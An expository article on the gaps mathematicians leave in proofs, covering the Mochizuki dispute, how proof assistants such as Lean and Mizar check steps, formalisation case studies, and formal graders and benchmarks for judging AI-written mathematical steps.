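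Mochizuki released his proof in 2012 in four long papers that develop a new theory. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him in 2018 and afterwards reported a gap in the proof of Corollary 3.12 that they thought no small change could fix. The theory uses several copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that once one identifies these copies with each other consistently, the inequality the proof needs no longer follows. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory, because the argument depends on keeping the copies distinct.

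A journal based in Kyoto published the papers in 2021, but this didn't end the dispute. De Toffoli had written in 2020 that many mathematicians thought the argument had serious gaps, while others said it lacked an audience trained to understand it.

Aberdein (2022), in *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics*, suggests that the controversy may be a deep disagreement, one that resists rational resolution even when both sides are careful and unbiased. On his definition, a disagreement is deep if the two sides hold theories whose key concepts can't be matched up without changing their meaning. The argument about the copies could be an example, since each side may be rejecting a step that the other never meant to defend.

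Standards that depend on a reader don't help much here, because they don't specify who the reader should be. If the relevant experts are number theorists in general, the proof doesn't look transferable, and a typical member of the community can't fill the gap in a reasonable time. If they are the few people who have spent years on Mochizuki's theory, the proof may meet both standards. But critics could fairly object to a community whose members qualify partly by accepting the argument.

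A complete formal proof would show that the conjecture follows from the axioms. A failed attempt to formalise Corollary 3.12 would settle much less, because Mochizuki could say that the formalisers had misread him. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) observe in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that mathematicians almost never resolve a disagreement by formalising the disputed argument. Lasting disputes are unusual anyway. Tatton-Brown notes that a mathematician who thinks a proof is valid can generally either convince others or come to see a flaw in it.

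### What a proof is for

Weatherall and Wolfson think that the debate about the standard view gives formal correctness too much importance. They argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof's epistemic value, by which they mean how well the proof serves the purposes for which mathematicians use proofs.

Their argument that formal correctness isn't sufficient is the stronger half of their case. A formally correct proof can establish something that interests nobody, or be impossible for anyone to understand. The mathematician William Thurston thought the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and the proof didn't help them do so. He thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

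They use fruitful mistakes to argue that correctness isn't necessary. Henri Poincaré founded algebraic topology in 1895 with a paper so full of errors that he published five supplements to it, which still didn't settle everything. He claimed that a three-dimensional space must be a sphere if a certain algebraic test can't distinguish it from one. He later found a counterexample, which led him to the better question now known as the Poincaré conjecture.

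Weatherall and Wolfson accept that a mistaken proof doesn't by itself justify a theorem, which ultimately needs a correct argument. They think the value of proof lies in the whole process of making, checking and improving arguments. They see formal logic as a mathematical model of that process, much as Newton's theory is a model of how the planets move. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, it was the theory that was wrong. Similarly, if mathematicians came to accept a proof that no known formal system could express, logicians would probably look for a new system.

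This is difficult to apply to a single step. Historians can see that Poincaré's errors were fruitful, but somebody marking the paper in 1895 could not have known, and most errors lead nowhere. Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that even a sound AI-generated proof has value only insofar as it stimulates mathematicians' own work. That view is about the purpose of mathematics and has no bearing on whether the proof's steps follow.

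### Step 4 again

G. H. Hardy and E. M. Wright's textbook on number theory gives no reason for step 4 of the √2 proof, and Hamami uses this as an example of a gap that a reader can fill. Some beginners will have to stop and find the argument about odd numbers. If the book had proved the general fact a page earlier, they could have accepted the step immediately. Either way, the step passes under Hamami's version of the standard view. The corresponding step in the false proof about √4 fails because its claim is false, so no reader can prove it.

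Hamami's earlier definition leads to the same verdicts for number theory as people practise it today. Step 4 is also transferable, since it will convince any expert, and it has no error to fix. The √4 proof cannot be repaired because its conclusion is false.

Fallis and De Toffoli think it matters who wrote the line. If a student can answer "why?", the gap was probably enthymematic, meaning that she left out reasoning she had in mind, and her belief in the theorem is justified. A marker who has only the written proof should ask her rather than choose between a pass and a fail.

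On Weatherall and Wolfson's view, there is a case for including the reason even when every reader could supply it. One way to justify step 4 is that 2 is prime, and a prime that divides p × p must divide p. The same reason shows that √3, √5 and √7 are irrational, and it explains why the argument fails for 4. Readers learn more from a proof that includes this reason than from Hardy and Wright's, though it is no more correct.

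## What has formalisation shown about the steps mathematicians skip?

When people write out a proof's skipped steps in full for a proof assistant, most of the steps turn out to be right, though filling them in can take years. A few have turned out to be wrong. In the best-known cases, mathematicians repaired the proof and the theorem still held.

### What a proof assistant does with a step

Lean, like most proof assistants, uses separate programs to find proofs and to check them. The *kernel*, which is fairly small, accepts a finished formal proof only if every inference follows the system's basic rules. Programs called *tactics* search for those inferences so that the user doesn't have to write them. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof or may produce a bad one, but the kernel checks whatever it produces, so the fault shouldn't let a false theorem through.

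Step 4 of the √2 proof, "p squared is even, so p is even", takes one line in Lean:

`have h4 : 2 ∣ p := Nat.prime_two.dvd_of_dvd_pow h3`

Here h3 labels the earlier fact that 2 divides p². The line cites a lemma from Lean's library, Mathlib, which states that a prime dividing a power of a number also divides the number. The lemma requires a proof that the divisor is prime, and `Nat.prime_two` supplies one for 2. The kernel would accept the matching step of the false √4 proof this way only if the user supplied a proof that 4 is prime.

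A user who doesn't want to search for the lemma can try a tactic. `omega` can't prove the step, because it handles linear arithmetic and p² isn't linear. `simp` can prove the step if the user supplies Mathlib's rule about even powers. So what a line may leave out depends on the tactic and on what other people have already added to the library.

The same division exists in HOL, an older proof assistant. In *A Mizar Mode for HOL*, Harrison complains that most ways of writing HOL proofs make users spell out even the most obvious steps. His example is the step from a = 0 · x to a = 0, using the theorem that a product is zero exactly when one of its factors is. A mathematician does this at a glance, but it takes several inferences when each must follow a basic rule. Harrison therefore gave HOL a command that searches for the missing inferences and translates what it finds into basic rules.

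He borrowed the idea from Mizar, a proof assistant that dates from 1973. A Mizar user writes a statement, then the word "by" and the facts it rests on, and a checker program then decides whether the statement follows. But Mizar has no small kernel, and Carneiro (2023), who rewrote the system in *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust*, found that most of its verification code must be correct for its results to be reliable. There is no exact specification to compare the code with, so in practice a Mizar proof is whatever Mizar accepts. Carneiro found four bugs that could have let Mizar accept a false theorem, although nothing in its library of over 65,000 theorems relied on them.

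Carneiro also found a familiar kind of gap in the checker itself. Mizar lets users write "P[1] & ... & P[3]", with the dots, and treats this as equivalent to saying that P holds for every whole number from 1 to 3. This relies on there being no whole number strictly between a and a + 1. Mathematicians can easily prove that, but Mizar doesn't require anyone to supply the proof before the checker starts using it.

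### Attempts to define an obvious step

The designer of a checker has to decide how much a single line may skip. *Mizar Proof Structure* describes Mizar's aim as accepting steps that are neither too strong nor too simple for people to understand. Lightman and colleagues had a similar aim for their labellers' 30-second limit, but a program needs an exact rule.

In 1981, the logician Martin Davis proposed a definition of an obvious inference. As Alama and Kahle restate it in *Checking proofs*, a conclusion φ is an obvious consequence of a set of premises Γ if there is a Herbrand proof of φ from Γ that instantiates each quantified premise at most once. Instantiating a general premise means applying it to a particular thing. Roughly, a Herbrand proof chooses instances of the general premises and then derives the conclusion from them using only the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if".

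Step 4 is obvious in this sense if the proof can cite the general fact behind it:

$$p^2 \text{ is even}, \quad \forall x\,(x^2 \text{ is even} \rightarrow x \text{ is even}) \;\;\therefore\;\; p \text{ is even}$$

Setting x = p once is enough. The following inference, which Alama and Kahle take from the computer scientist Piotr Rudnicki, is valid but not obvious:

$$\varphi(a), \quad \forall x\,(\varphi(x) \rightarrow \varphi(f(x))) \;\;\therefore\;\; \varphi(f(f(a)))$$

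Suppose that 0 is even and that adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. Then 0 + 2 + 2 is even, but proving this uses the second premise twice, first for 0 and then for 0 + 2.

Davis's limit keeps the search manageable. If a program may use each premise any number of times, the possible combinations soon become too many to try, and no program can settle every case. But the definition matches the ordinary meaning of "obvious" only loosely. It excludes Rudnicki's example, which most people would find obvious. It also places no limit on reasoning without general statements. If somebody wrote out a hard sudoku as a long list of facts about individual squares, the solution would count as an obvious consequence of the list.

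Rudnicki discussed problems with Davis's definition in a 1987 paper and proposed a second characterisation, meant for proof checkers, that leads directly to a procedure for testing a step. Mizar's notion of obviousness, as Harrison describes it, also allows only one use of each general premise, but users can get round the limit by listing a premise twice after "by". Harrison calls this an artificial hack, but notes that mathematicians do something similar when they write "using transitivity twice".

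Even people who worked on Mizar disagreed about Davis's criterion in a 2004 mailing-list exchange. Rudnicki took it to cover cases where the premises force a unique choice of instances. Andrzej Trybulec, who designed Mizar, replied in *Unique substitution* that it requires only that some choice works, and that the obvious problem is how to find that choice. He also didn't want to add a special rule that might help with one inference in a thousand.

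### How the checker changes the proof

The effect of these limits is easiest to see in a small proof. Alama and Kahle use the fact that if a set X is contained in Y, it is also contained in the union of Z and Y. They take three lemmas for granted:

1. If X is contained in Y, and Y in Z, then X is contained in Z.
2. X is contained in the union of X and Y.
3. If X is contained in Y, then the union of X and Z is contained in the union of Y and Z.

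Their Mizar proof uses each lemma on its own line, and the checker rejected every attempt to shorten it. They attribute this to a ban on multiple instances of general premises, similar to Davis's. But a short argument uses lemmas 1 and 2 only once each. Y is contained in the union of Z and Y by lemma 2, and X is contained in Y, so lemma 1 gives the result. This should count as obvious by Davis's definition, leaving aside the order of the sets in the union, which Mizar handles automatically.

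The limit that mattered was apparently the number of general premises the checker would combine in one step. When Alama and Kahle let it combine two, it accepted the fact in one line from lemmas 1 and 2. In a 2007 message, Trybulec announced a Mizar checker that could combine two statements in a very restricted situation, and he expected to relax the restrictions later. The Mizar checker that Carneiro describes tries each general premise separately, then in pairs, and then stops.

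The number of lines in a proof can change while the idea behind it stays the same. Trybulec and Blair (1985) showed this in *Computer aided reasoning* by writing two proofs of one proposition, based on the same idea, for different checkers. The stronger checker used Davis's notion of obviousness.

A stronger checker, which accepts larger steps, isn't always better for people. Hoover and Rudnicki (1996) used a simplified version of Mizar to check about 50 small proofs per student in a first-year logic course. A checker that accepted only basic rules would have made the longer proofs tedious and hidden their main idea, but Hoover and Rudnicki felt theirs was too strong for the first weeks, when students needed practice with small steps. The students still wrote smaller steps than the checker required, perhaps because the instructors had told them to make each step obvious to themselves.

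*Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial* (2014) reports that steps obvious to the writer are often not obvious to the checker, and vice versa. The course notes *Inference Rules for Quantified Formulas and Equality* give an example of a step that Mizar accepts although no single basic rule covers it: if P holds for a but not for c, and a equals b, then b is not c. Mizar also has tools that find references a proof doesn't need, but the author decides whether to delete them, because a redundant reference may help a reader.

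All this makes a rejection hard to interpret. Alama and Kahle quote Rudnicki's warning that a rejection means only that the checker could not certify the inference, not that the inference is invalid. He compared the situation to a conversation in which one person doesn't see why a conclusion follows but agrees once the other explains.

### How much longer is a formal proof?

The usual measure is the *de Bruijn factor*, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal proof it formalises. It is named after N. G. de Bruijn, who started Automath, one of the first proof assistants, in the 1960s. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk compressed the formal and informal texts before comparing them, so that long names and indentation would count for less, and found factors of around four. He also estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week.

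Individual steps vary a lot around an average like this. Step 4 has 32 characters in English ("p squared is even, so p is even.") and 50 in the Lean version above, a factor of about 1.6 before compression. The factor is small only because Mathlib already contains the lemma about primes. Without it, a user would have to add the argument about odd numbers or prove the lemma first.

The factor would also be much larger if users had to write every basic inference themselves. Alama and Kahle compare two formal proofs about the elements that belong to exactly one of two sets. The Mizar proof has three steps, while a version in a textbook system of natural deduction has 44 numbered lines, even with some shortcuts. They think the Mizar proof may be better for readers because it does little more than apply two definitions, whereas the main idea of the longer proof is hard to find. They say the Mizar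 proof still has gaps, but that a program can fill each of them by search.

### What people found in the gaps

Formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture took a great deal of work and computing time. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on large computer calculations, and the referees said they were 99% certain of it. Hales started the Flyspeck project to remove the remaining doubt, and his team finished a formal proof in 2014 using HOL Light and Isabelle. Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

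The text of Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture had errors, and Hales and colleagues published a list of corrections in 2010. Hales also reorganised the argument to make it easier to formalise. The formal proof therefore confirms the conjecture but not every step of the 1998 proof.

In a 255-page paper published in 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson proved the **odd order theorem**, which states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning roughly that it can be built up from commutative groups. A team led by Georges Gonthier spent six years formalising a later version of the proof in Coq (now called Rocq), finishing in 2012. They found only minor mistakes, which they could fix.

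The formalisation of Feit and Thompson's proof has about 150,000 lines, or nearly 600 for each page of the original paper. The team also had to formalise much of the algebra that Feit and Thompson could assume their readers knew, so this ratio shouldn't be treated as a de Bruijn factor. Writing down that background was a large part of the work of filling the gaps.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment began in December 2020, when Peter Scholze challenged others to formalise a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about *liquid vector spaces*, which are part of a new approach to analysis. Scholze thought it might be his most important theorem so far but wasn't completely sure of the proof. Johan Commelin led a group that checked the hardest part in Lean within about six months and the whole theorem by July 2022.

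The proof was correct apart from small imprecisions, one of which worried Scholze. It concerned the size of an element in a quotient space, where each element has many representatives and its size is the greatest lower bound of their sizes. There may be no representative that reaches this bound, just as the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... never reach their greatest lower bound of 0. The repair needed only minor changes. Scholze thought an informal check would probably have missed the problem, and said it was exactly the kind of oversight he had been worried about.

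**Terence Tao** found a small but real error in his own work in 2023, while he was formalising a paper about an inequality in Lean. One expression in the proof was

$$\frac12 \log \frac{n-1}{n-k-1}$$

which makes no sense when n = 3 and k = 2, because the denominator is then 0. He noticed this when he needed to show that n − 3 was positive but had only assumed that n was greater than 2. The argument still worked for larger n, so he treated the small cases separately and changed some constants. The theorem survived. This is the kind of error that a human grader could easily pass, since the line looks right and is right for nearly all values of n.

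The error in work on the Morse lemma was more serious. The lemma says that in a hyperbolic space, a path that is nearly as short as possible stays close to the shortest path between the same two points. Vladimir Shchur published a theorem in 2013 on how close it has to stay. While formalising the proof in Isabelle, Sébastien Gouëzel found a gap that a routine argument couldn't fill. The main theorem was still true, and he and Shchur published a corrected proof, which Gouëzel also checked in Isabelle.

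In late 2024, Kevin Buzzard, who is leading a project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, described another real error. His planned route used crystalline cohomology, a theory that depends on an algebraic tool called divided powers. Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were formalising this tool from a 1965 paper by Norbert Roby when they found that one of its lemmas was wrong. Mathematicians had relied on the theory for decades, and Buzzard was confident that someone could repair it. A colleague then pointed him to a different proof of Roby's results in a book by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus.

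These cases give more reason to trust experts about which theorems are true than to trust each line of a published proof. But people tend to formalise theorems that specialists already believe, and a project that got stuck on a false theorem might never produce a paper. So we can't conclude from these examples that errors in ordinary papers are nearly always repairable.

### Machine-checked proofs by AI

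AI systems can now write long formal proofs, so filling gaps takes people much less time. In early 2026 the company Math, Inc. used its system Gauss to complete a Lean proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorem on the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions. Human mathematicians had started the project two years earlier and written a detailed plan for it.

People still have to check what such a proof proves, though they don't have to check its steps by hand. Suppose the formal version of Viazovska's theorem defined a packing so that the spheres' centres had to form a lattice (a regular grid). The kernel would correctly accept a proof of that statement, but the statement would leave out every irregular arrangement, and Hans Blichfeldt had already proved this narrower result in 1935.

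Problem 124 on a list of questions by Paul Erdős asks when all large whole numbers are sums of powers of certain given numbers. In late 2025 the AI system Aristotle produced a valid Lean proof for it, but the formal statement allowed the sums to use 1 as a power. This made the problem considerably easier than a version that Erdős and others had studied in a 1996 paper.

The reader has to check the definitions as well as the final statement. For sphere packing, that includes the formal definition of density, since the packing extends through infinite space. Even familiar symbols need checking. Mathlib defines division by zero as zero, so a formula can have a value in Lean where it would be undefined in an ordinary paper. The reader should also check the proof's axioms, which Lean can list, because anyone can "prove" a theorem by adding it as an axiom.

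Once people have checked all this, they have very good reason to believe the theorem, but less reason to believe each line of the accompanying paper, because a formal proof can fill a gap with a different argument from the author's or avoid a faulty step altogether.

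## Can a proof assistant grade steps written in ordinary language?

A proof assistant such as Lean can grade a written step only after a person or a program translates it into a formal claim. If the proof assistant accepts a proof of the claim, the step is probably sound. If nobody finds a proof, the step may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may have been too weak to find one.

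### From a sentence to a grade

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, give an example from a school problem. A shirt costs 14.40 dollars after a 60% discount, and a model writes that the original price was 36 dollars. A formal grader could handle the step like this:

1. Collect the assumptions in force. If s is the sale price and p the original price, these are s = 14.40 and s = 0.4p.
2. Translate the step into a formal claim, p = 36.
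3. Search for a proof that the claim follows from the assumptions, written as

$$s = 14.40,\quad s = 0.4p \;\;\vdash\;\; p = 36$$

4. Return a grade.

This proof is easy. But suppose the translator misread "60% off" and wrote s = 0.6p. Then p would be 24, so the right answer would fail and a model that answered 24 would pass. As *FormalProofBench* (2026) notes, Lean can't catch this kind of mistake, because it checks only the proof.

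Collecting the assumptions is also hard, because some of them may be false. Suppose the grader includes an earlier line, 7 × 8 = 54. This contradicts ordinary arithmetic, and in formal logic anything follows from a contradiction. Lean would accept a proof of "so 7 × 8 + 1 = 55", which seems reasonable, but also of "so 7 × 8 + 1 = 1,000". The √2 proof has the same problem, because it deliberately assumes something false. A strong enough prover could derive from its first two lines that p is divisible by 5. The grader could first check the assumptions for contradictions, but this would also flag every proof by contradiction.

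| Stage | Why a right step might fail | Why a wrong step might pass |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting assumptions | A condition that the reader takes for granted is missing | The list includes a false line, or a condition the solver never established |
| Translating | The formal claim is false, or stronger than the written one | The formal claim is weaker than the written one |
| Proving | The prover gives up too soon | This shouldn't happen if Lean's kernel works correctly |

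### A denominator that might be zero

Missing conditions are especially common in calculus. Suppose a student wants the limit of (x² − 4)/(x − 2) as x approaches 2, and writes:

$$\frac{x^2-4}{x-2} = x + 2, \quad \text{so the limit is } 4.$$

Most readers would mark this step correct. The numerator factors as (x − 2)(x + 2), and cancelling x − 2 is fine as long as x isn't 2. The student doesn't mention that condition, but readers supply it without much thought because a limit as x approaches 2 doesn't depend on what happens at 2.

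In a literal translation, the equation must hold for every real number x. At x = 2 the left side is 0, because Lean defines division by zero as 0, and the right side is 4. The formal claim is therefore false, and a prover could refute it. If the translator adds the assumption x ≠ 2, the claim becomes true and easy to prove.

The translator should add a condition to a step only if the context supplies it. Suppose a solver of x² + x = 0 divides by x without stating that x ≠ 0, and concludes that x + 1 = 0. The step is wrong because x = 0 is a solution, and nothing in the problem rules it out. Adding x ≠ 0 would turn this wrong step into a right one. The grader therefore needs to know enough about limits and equations to see which conditions the context supplies.

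In *ProofGap*, Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) wrote the convention about limits into a checker for calculus solutions. When a proof replaces one expression with another inside a limit, the two must agree near the point where the limit is taken, but they need not agree at the point itself. The student's step would meet that requirement.

Lean's treatment of division can also make a formal grader more lenient than a human one. The claim that (1/x)² = 1/x² for every real x is true in Lean, because both sides are 0 when x is 0. A strict human marker might well object that neither side is defined there.

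### Adding formal checks to a PRM

Liu and colleagues built Safe, a full grader of this kind. GPT-4o translated the steps into formal claims. It was told it could skip simple, intuitive steps but had to check all numerical operations. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a specialised model, then had up to 16 attempts to prove each claim. Every step ended in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved.

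Liu and colleagues expected many unproved steps to be right, so they didn't reject all of them. They trained a very small neural network to read the sequence of states for a whole solution and predict whether its final answer was correct. They then combined this prediction with the score from an ordinary PRM.

Safe, which combines two graders, was tested on choosing among five solutions to each problem, with four models writing the solutions and three sets of problems. It did better than the Math-Shepherd PRM in all 12 cases, by 0.2 to 3.0 percentage points. Part of that gain probably comes from combining any two graders. With Llama 3.1 on competition problems, Safe reached 60.0%, while the best pairing of a PRM with an outcome reward model reached 59.6%. With DeepSeek-Math, the difference was larger (52.4% against 50.1%). Safe also needed roughly four to eight times as many model calls as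 a PRM.

Each stage adds noise. Out of 43,652 steps, 30,809 (71%) produced a valid Lean statement, and the prover proved 25,017 of those (81%). GPT-4o-mini judged that 81% of the statements matched the written step well and that nearly all the rest matched it poorly. We can't tell from these totals whether the poor translations were the ones the prover failed on. If it proved some of them, those steps passed because the prover had proved a different claim from the one written.

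Steps the prover could prove came from solutions with a correct final answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for steps it couldn't. The formal result therefore carries some information, but this comparison doesn't test the grades directly, because a sound step can easily appear in a solution that goes wrong elsewhere.

### What a failed proof is worth

The best evidence comes from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, who had Claude models write each step in prose and in Lean at the same time instead of translating finished solutions. The models did not see whether Lean accepted their steps. A second model read Lean's error messages and decided whether the error was in the mathematics or only in the formal code. When a proof compiled, this model also checked that the prose matched the code.

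In an audit of the labels, another model, Claude Opus 5, looked for errors in the prose without seeing the labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. If its judgments are reliable, the "correct" labels seem much more trustworthy than the "incorrect" ones.

Many of the bad failures had recognisable causes, such as asking an automatic tactic to do something it could not. In a second audit, the judge considered 77% to 93% of the failing steps in these categories sound, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed those proofs from the data. In each of the two largest categories they kept, the judge still found that 13 of 30 steps labelled wrong were sound. Even so, a verifier trained on the labels beat one trained on PRM800K's human labels on four of five benchmarks.

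A failure can also mean that the task and the proof assistant use different rules of logic. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) tested Lean on 187 questions from puzzles in which anything the facts don't imply counts as false. Lean agreed with 99.0% of the "true" answers but only 36.6% of the "false" ones. If a puzzle never mentions whether Anne is kind, the expected answer is that she isn't, but Lean can't prove it either way.

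### Training on steps that are already formal

Another way to avoid translation errors is to grade steps that were formal from the start, and hope that a PRM trained on them can also judge ordinary prose. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe their version, FoVer, in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. They had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, write solutions to logic problems and formal proofs of answers to school word problems. The dataset has 40,000 steps, half labelled correct and half incorrect.

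For the logic problems, the labels came from Z3, a program that searches for a way to make a set of formulas true together. Suppose a model outputs a step that derives C from B and "if A then B". Z3 searches for a case in which both premises are true and C is false, and finds one, so the step is wrong. This counterexample is stronger evidence of an error than a failed search for a proof.

For the word problems, Kamoi and colleagues had Isabelle check each step while treating the others as correct. They did this with "sorry", a placeholder that makes Isabelle accept a line without proof. A step can therefore be labelled correct even if it follows a mistake, whereas Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues would fail it. Using a proof assistant doesn't settle how to label such steps.

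One training example shows how a FoVer label can be correct even when the formal translation is bad. The original problem is about the ages of two people, Jorge and Simon. The formal version defines Simon's age in 2010 as his current age plus (2010 − 2022 + 2005), which makes no sense. The model later replaced the bracket with 83. FoVer correctly labels this step as wrong, because 83 doesn't follow from the formal definition.

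Training on these labels improved the PRMs' judgment of ordinary solutions. Kamoi and colleagues measured how often a PRM scored a randomly chosen right step above a randomly chosen wrong one on ProcessBench. This rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for the Llama model and from 75.9% to 85.8% for the Qwen model. The gains were smaller when the PRMs chose among seven solutions to each maths problem, from 53.0% to 54.7% for Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% for Qwen.

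The training may also have made the PRMs too strict. In one solution, a model looking for a whole number x rounded 245/45 = 5.444... and wrote that x was less than 5.44. The rounding can't affect the answer, which is 5. The untrained Llama model scored the step 1.00, and the trained one scored it 0.68. This is only one example, but we'd expect this sort of error from a PRM that learned from formal proofs, where any rounding must be stated.

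### Closing the gaps in a calculus textbook

ProofGap tests the proving stage on its own. Xie and colleagues started with solutions to 3,015 exercises from B. P. Demidovich's *Problems in Mathematical Analysis*. A language model rewrote each solution in a structured language that kept its steps. The researchers' software then made the hidden parts explicit. For instance, it had to decide whether |x| meant the absolute value of a number or the size of a set, and it split a < b < c into separate claims. The result was 26,116 local proof obligations, about 8.7 per exercise, each of the form

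$$\Gamma \vdash g$$

Here g is the new claim and Γ contains everything available at that point, including the claims of earlier steps. GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, translated the obligations into Lean. Other model instances reviewed the translations, and people decided the cases that at least one instance flagged.

Eight standard Lean tactics together closed 11.2% of the gaps. A grader that relied on them would reject nearly nine out of ten of these textbook steps. Three specialised provers, each with eight attempts per gap, closed between 32% and 35%.

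General-purpose models did much better on a subset of 280 gaps, which Xie and colleagues balanced by topic and length of the reference proof. Each gap came from a different exercise, and the models also tried to prove the complete exercises. The table gives the percentage that each model proved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Model | All gaps | Gaps with a 1–2 line proof | Gaps with a proof of 16+ lines | Complete exercises |
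|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.86 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 21.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.86 | 98.6 | 65.7 | 13.93 |
| Kimi-K3 | 81.07 | 98.6 | 34.3 | 8.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.50 | 100.0 | 12.9 | 5.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.00 | 97.1 | 11.4 | 3.21 |

The first and last columns score different tasks, not one task at two levels of difficulty. For a gap, the model is given the results of all the earlier steps, and the textbook has already chosen what to prove next. For a complete exercise, the model has to find the argument itself and prove every part. If a model closed each gap with probability 0.8786, independently of the others, it would close all the gaps in a nine-step solution only 31% of the time. The model also gets more attempts when it works gap by gap, since eight attempts at each of nine gaps makes 72, compared with eight for the complete exercise.

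ProofGap also can't measure how well a grader detects wrong steps, because it contains none. Every gap comes from a textbook solution and has a reference proof that Lean accepts. It can measure how often a grader would fail a provable step because its prover was too weak. For the two best models on the balanced subset, that happened about 12% of the time, even though they didn't have to do the translation themselves.

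### Good proofs that models can't formalise

The same weakness is much more visible when a model has to formalise a whole proof. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 theorems in analysis, half at undergraduate level and half from doctoral exams. Experts wrote the Lean statements, and three other experts reviewed each statement by translating it back into ordinary mathematics.

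The experts often had to state conditions missing from the original. In one exam problem, students must prove that a closed convex set C, in a certain kind of space, contains a point nearest to any given point. This is false if C is empty. No student would lose marks for ignoring that case, but the Lean version must include the condition that C has at least one point.

Z.ai's open model GLM-5.1 wrote informal proofs that GPT-5.5 judged fully correct for 90 of the undergraduate theorems and 75 of the doctoral ones. When it had to prove the same theorems in Lean, it proved one undergraduate theorem and no doctoral ones in 32 attempts each. GPT-5.5 was the strongest formal prover, proving 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of the doctoral ones in eight attempts. GPT-5.5 may have judged the informal proofs too generously, but it would have to be wrong about nearly all of GLM-5.1's to explain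 such a large difference.

Pu and colleagues examined a sample of failures from three other models and found that most involved broken references to the Lean library or unfinished proofs. Other proofs failed because they mixed up two kinds of number, such as ordinary real numbers and the extended ones that Lean uses for measures. These failures are weak evidence of whether the informal argument was right.

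These scores are low partly because the models had to write each proof in one attempt, without running Lean and correcting their mistakes. *AutoformBench* (2026) gives an agent tools to search the library and compile its work as often as needed, and the agent is expected to build any missing theory. If it gives up before using a tenth of its budget, it gets a message telling it to keep working. A grader could use agents like this, but running one on every line of every solution would be expensive.

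### What a stronger prover would let through

Better provers will wrongly reject fewer steps, but they will also accept steps with larger gaps. For example, a student might write "suppose √2 = p/q" and then, on the next line, "this is impossible". The second line follows, and a prover can confirm it immediately because Lean's library contains the theorem that √2 is irrational, but a teacher would give the student almost no credit. The bare claim that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime would also pass once the prover found the factors or retrieved them.

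A designer could limit the prover to small steps, but Lean's standard tactics are a poor way to set that limit because they reject most of the steps in the Demidovich solutions.

A formal proof also doesn't show that a step helps. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that a step can be true on its own but useless for the current goal. In the middle of the √2 proof, Lean would accept "q + 0 = q" however many times the student wrote it.

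## Can every step pass and the argument still fail?

An argument can fail even when a grader has passed every step. The grader may have wrongly passed one step in a long list, or the steps may not fit together, which a grader can miss by reading them one at a time.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and each is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is only

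$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

With 0.999 per step, the chance is 0.90. But Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, point out that even at this accuracy, a proof with more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. They trace the argument back to David Hume.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. Someone who misunderstands a definition will probably go wrong every time she uses it. If the 100 steps form 20 groups of five, and the steps in each group are either all right or all wrong, the chance that all 100 are right rises to 0.99²⁰, or 0.82.

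Dependence between steps can also lower the chance that the whole proof is right. Suppose we know that exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Then each step is 99% likely to be right, but the chance that all of them are right is zero. So if we know only that each step is 99% likely to be right, the chance that the whole proof is right could be anything from 0% to 99%.

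Multiplying the step scores avoids this problem if the grader scores each step assuming the earlier ones are right. If exactly one of the 100 steps is bad, the last step must then score 0, because if the first 99 are right, it must be the bad one. A grader that judges each step on its own would give it 0.99.

### Why explaining more can lower the score

Multiplying step scores also has an awkward effect on gaps. Suppose a PRM gives 0.95 to step 4 of the √2 proof, "p squared is even, so p is even", and the author then replaces it with the full argument:

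1. Suppose p is odd.
2. Then p = 2m + 1 for some whole number m.
3. So p² = 4m² + 4m + 1.
4. This is odd, because 4m² + 4m is even.
5. But p² is even, so p is even.

If each new line scores 0.98, their product is 0.90, so the proof's score has gone down even though the proof has become easier to check. Every line would need about 0.99 to keep the original score. A careful reader would normally be more confident after seeing the reason, but a PRM that rarely gives more than 0.98 lowers the product by about 2% for every line, however obvious.

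The minimum behaves better here, rising from 0.95 to 0.98. But it ignores length, so a hundred steps at 0.98 get the same score as one, although their product is 0.13.

### How can long proofs be reliable at all?

In 2021 the philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad asked how mathematicians can rely on informal proofs, given this arithmetic. He accepts the standard view that informal proofs correspond to formal ones, but a formal proof can need thousands of inferences, and one bad inference invalidates it. An informal proof gives readers less detail to check, and readers also make mistakes.

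His answer is that mathematicians organise their arguments to reduce what a reader has to check, rather than treating a proof as a flat list of inferences. Once a lemma is proved, they can use it without rechecking its proof. Analogies also save work. The proof that ordinary whole numbers factor uniquely into primes carries over almost unchanged to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. A reader who knows the original proof can concentrate on where the two kinds of number differ.

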